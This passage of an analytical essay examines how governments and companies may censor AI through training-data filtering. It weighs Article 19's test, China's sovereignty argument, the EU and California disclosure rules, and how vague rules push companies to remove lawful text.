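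The most useful disclosure would be the number of documents on particular subjects before and after each filter. If a company kept 40% of its Chinese pages about the 2008 Beijing Olympics but only 2% of those about the 1989 protests, its own filter would be removing coverage of the protests. If it kept 40% of both but had few pages about the protests to begin with, the shortage would come from the web. The company should also publish its filtering rules and keyword lists so that outsiders can run them on an open crawl and check the counts.

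Outsiders would also need a base model saved before the company added any example conversations or other text meant to shape its behavior. Tice and colleagues found that text added late in pretraining can have a large effect, so such text may already have shaped a model that a company calls "base". Researchers could test the saved model on sensitive facts and on equally obscure facts about other countries, with a Western base model as a control.

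To check for censorship in post-training, researchers would need the company to release its example answers on political subjects and the instructions it gave to the people or models that rated answers. Comparing the same model with and without the online guardrail would show how the guardrail changes its answers.

Chinese companies already have some of these records, such as the keyword lists and test questions they submit when they register a chatbot. Publishing them would reveal much about what a company wants its model to avoid, but only the document counts would show how much a filter removed from the training data.

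## When does regulating training data become censorship?

A law requiring companies to publish their keyword lists and document counts would regulate training data, but few people would call it censorship. Requiring companies to delete child abuse images does fit a common definition of censorship, because the government compels the removal, yet hardly anyone objects to it. Every state forbids some content, so arguments about censorship are mostly about which restrictions a government can justify and who gets to judge.

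### The test in Article 19

The best-known international standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966. It protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and pass on information, including across borders. A government may restrict that freedom only under three conditions, which the experts who monitor the treaty explain in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011):

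1. A law must set the restriction. It has to be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
2. The restriction must serve a listed aim: other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It has to be the least intrusive measure that would work, and the government has to show a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

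Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. According to IRIS Merlin's *Human Rights Committee*, a summary in a European legal newsletter, these bans must also meet Article 19's conditions for restricting expression.

The treaty does not bind every government equally. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but American courts do not apply it directly. All members of the European Union have ratified it. The committee's comments on how to interpret the treaty are influential but not legally binding, so the test is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what a court would do.

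It also needs some adapting to training data, because the right belongs to people, not models. If a filter drops the Lagos nurse's post about a hospital strike, anyone can still read the post on her blog, so the filter restricts her much less than deleting the post from the web would. Filtering could affect readers more than it affects her, especially readers who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

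The third condition is the hardest to apply. A filter sorts millions of documents by category, without anyone showing that each one is connected to a threat. A government could often achieve its aim with a guardrail on public chatbots instead, which is less intrusive because the information stays in the model. But deleting a narrow body of dangerous facts from an open-weight model's training data may be the least intrusive measure that works.

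In a case similar to the nurse's, the committee found that national security did not justify restricting a statement in support of a labor dispute, even though the statement called for a national strike. A rule requiring developers to delete reports of a hospital strike because the reports might undermine social stability would probably fail for the same reason.

### The argument from sovereignty

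The Chinese government rejects outside judgment of its content rules. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2021), a position paper in the state newspaper China Daily, asserts each state's right to choose its own internet policies "free from any external interference". Xi Jinping defended the restrictions themselves in 2015, saying, "Freedom is what order is meant for, and order is the guarantee for freedom" (Shine, *Xi promotes cyber sovereignty*).

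China has since extended the argument to AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on suppliers of AI products to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". In July 2026, the ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) proposed a principle of "digital sovereignty" as the next step after "cyber sovereignty". Xi added a cultural argument that month, saying in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) that AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries".

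Other governments find at least part of China's approach attractive. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said the organization would respect sovereignty. Joining does not commit a country to China's content rules, but many governments share the worry that a few foreign companies will decide what their citizens hear. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

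The worry is reasonable, because GPT-4's judgements of hate speech matched American labels more often than Singaporean ones, and Singaporeans did not vote for that. Zhang and Sastry also do not treat all censorship as wrong, because a state may have good reasons to limit disinformation during a conflict.

But sovereignty only settles which government decides, not what that government owes its own citizens, some of whom may want to read the texts it removes. If the rules also keep criticism of the rules out of chatbots, those citizens will find it harder to get the rules changed. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects a "margin of appreciation" for governments, meaning some latitude to judge for themselves whether a restriction is necessary. It also holds that a restriction meant to protect morals cannot be based on a single tradition.

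China also treats some values as universal. In its 2023 initiative, it lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values" and asks developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity or belief when they collect data. The initiative's appeal to local law also counts against some Chinese models. DeepSeek and Kimi avoid criticizing China when people ask in English, so a user in Canada can get answers shaped by Chinese norms that Canadian law does not require.

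### Europe's duties to describe and examine data

The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach, alongside China's content rules and the American conditions on purchases. It mainly requires developers to describe their training data and, for some systems, to check it for bias. It does not list political views that the data must contain or leave out.

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page official template. The template covers public datasets, private data, scraped pages, user data and synthetic text. Its section on processing covers only the removal of illegal content and limits on text and data mining, which mainly concern copyright. A company could therefore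 complete the template without explaining which pages its quality classifier favored.

The duty to publish summaries of training data took effect on August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office could start enforcing it a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. The Commission will not audit the content of the data but can act on complaints, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

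Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labeled as the required summary. They scored all five on 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency, and Phi-4 got 33%. On data scraped from public sources, Microsoft wrote only that it follows the laws on personal information. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so companies may take the duty more seriously now.

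Article 10 of the Act requires developers to examine training data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 10 usually wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot, so it wouldn't cover most of the filters that critics have audited.

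### Whether disclosure is enough, and whether it restricts speech

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that summaries of this kind show what is in a dataset but not why it is there. This gap is serious because a developer that filters for quality and one that filters on political grounds could publish the same list of sources.

A California law in force since January 2026 goes slightly further, requiring developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their data, and for what purpose. Early statements have been vague, with OpenAI's, for example, listing broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed data and data from users. Orr compares such statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

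Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces companies to speak and is an indirect attempt to influence a model's views by targeting its data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. He found no sign in the law of "any plan to regulate or censor models" because of their data. He thought customers were entitled to use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased.

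Bernal also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end, since the case may show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supports the law, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that without it, a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

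Bernal's view of censorship seems right for the law as written, because a company can comply without changing its corpus. Disclosure could still enable censorship if officials used the summaries to choose which companies to punish.

### Official pressure in India and Russia

Governments can also influence AI without detailed rules. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user in India that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said this broke India's rules for online platforms.

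On March 1 his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It also told them to make sure their models did not permit bias or threaten election integrity. Two weeks later, after the industry protested, the ministry dropped the permission requirement.

The first version would probably have failed the first condition of Article 19, because it did not define "unreliable" and let officials decide case by case. Between the two versions, Google announced that it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer in India. The company had already announced similar limits for other elections, so the minister's complaint may not have been the cause.

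Russia's government has criticized the data behind foreign models. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models were often biased and ignored Russian culture. Zhang and Sastry cite tests in which two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused many questions about Russian-born public figures. The refusals do not show that anyone ordered them. Russia imprisons people for opposing a war, so companies there have reason to be careful even without an order.

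### Four cases compared

The table applies the test to four rules. The assessments are rough. The neutrality clause is the version that remains in Pentagon contracts.

| | Removing child abuse images | China's ban on "harming the national image" | US neutrality clause | EU training summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Legislatures and courts | Regulators and a standards committee | The agency that buys the model | The AI Office |
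| Clear rule? | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Listed aim? | Yes, children's rights | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, the rights of others |
| Necessary and proportionate? | Yes | No | Unclear, but the burden is limited | Probably |
| Reach | Whole market | All public chatbots in China | Government purchases | Whole EU market |
| Open to challenge? | Yes, in most democracies | Barely | Yes, in court | Yes, in court |

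The first case is easy because the harm is direct and the category is narrow. Child protection organizations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so a developer can find copies without judging anyone's opinion. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 such images among those listed in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

A keyword filter meant to remove child sexual abuse material could also delete survivors' accounts and news reports, which the law does not forbid. Removing the abuse images may not stop a model from generating new ones, because it can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate this material, a rule that applies to what a system does rather than to its training data.

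"Harming the national image" fails most clearly. A true report about a polluted river could harm a country's image, and a developer cannot tell from that phrase whether to keep it. The listed aims include protecting reputations, but the UN Human Rights Committee interprets this to mean people's reputations, individually or as members of a community. It also considers heads of state and government legitimate subjects of criticism. The Chinese government could cite national security or public order instead, but it would have to show that specific texts pose a specific threat. A company can sue over some individual decisions in China, but the courts answer to the Communist Party.

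The neutrality clause is almost as vague, but it covers only what the government buys. Governments routinely choose the content of what they buy, such as school textbooks, so the clause may not be a restriction on expression. It would become one if the government imposed neutrality on the whole market. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

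The European summary removes no text, and it is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It does compel companies to publish something, and the UN Human Rights Committee counts the freedom not to express an opinion as part of freedom of expression, but a list of data sources is hardly an opinion. However, the summary may reveal too little to be useful.

### How vague rules lead to over-removal

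Governments leave most filtering to companies, which have to guess what officials will object to. A company risks a penalty if it keeps material that officials object to, but usually loses only some data if it deletes too much.

A simple calculation shows why the wording matters. Suppose keeping a document is worth *v* to a company, and keeping one that officials object to costs it *L*. If the probability of an objection is *p*, the company does better to delete the document whenever

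*p* > *v* / *L*

If an objection costs a company 1,000 times as much as a document is worth, the company should delete any document with more than a 0.1% chance of drawing one. Suppose officials would object to 10 of 1,000 documents about a protest. Under a clear rule, the company can identify those 10 and keep the other 990. Under a vague rule, all 1,000 may look equally risky, each with a 1% chance of an objection, so the company deletes them all.

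Smaller penalties also give a company less reason to delete borderline text. If the penalty for an objection were only 50 times the value of a document, the threshold would be 2% and the company would keep all 1,000 documents. Tolerating a few mistakes, as the Chinese data tests do, has the same effect.

No published study appears to have measured how much lawful text companies remove from training data because of vague rules. The closest evidence comes from older Chinese services. Zhang and Sastry describe research on mobile games, which found that publishers were largely responsible for keeping lists of banned words, though it was unclear whether any of the lists came from the government. Chinese AI developers similarly have to choose most of the words on their own lists.

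This arrangement makes responsibility hard to trace. If a list bans too much, the government can blame the company, and the company can blame the law. Secrecy also adds to the problem. Zhang and Sastry point out that users who do not know which words a service bans may avoid anything that seems even slightly controversial. Future web crawls would then contain less of that writing, even if no filter deleted any.

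Governments could reduce over-removal by defining banned content narrowly, publishing examples of borderline text that developers may keep, and penalizing excessive deletion. The last measure would resemble China's limit on how often chatbots may refuse acceptable questions. An equivalent rule for training data would require developers to keep a minimum share of lawful pages on sensitive subjects.

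### Whether a private filter can do the same harm

A company can remove lawful text from training data for its own reasons, with no government involved. If a model can't answer a question about a nurses' strike because the reports were removed, it makes little difference to the user who removed them. Zhang and Sastry write that biased moderation "may have the same effect as censorship", and cite research suggesting that conservative, transgender and Black social media users have more posts or accounts removed than others.

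The main difference between a company's filter and a government's rule is that a government can also stop competitors from training on the text and fine the person who wrote it. A private filter is therefore usually less harmful, provided that users have real alternatives. They have fewer alternatives than there are models, because models that share a blocklist are missing the same text.

Article 19 mainly binds states, but the UN Human Rights Committee also requires them to protect people's freedom of expression from private interference, as far as the right can apply between private parties. It is unclear how far this duty extends to training data. A government could cite it to order companies to keep certain text, but officials would then decide what counts as balanced, as they do under the American neutrality clause.

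States can protect users in less intrusive ways. The committee asks them to encourage independent and diverse media, partly for the sake of ethnic and linguistic minorities. For AI, that could mean funding open corpora in neglected languages or public models such as Apertus, so that one company's filter matters less.
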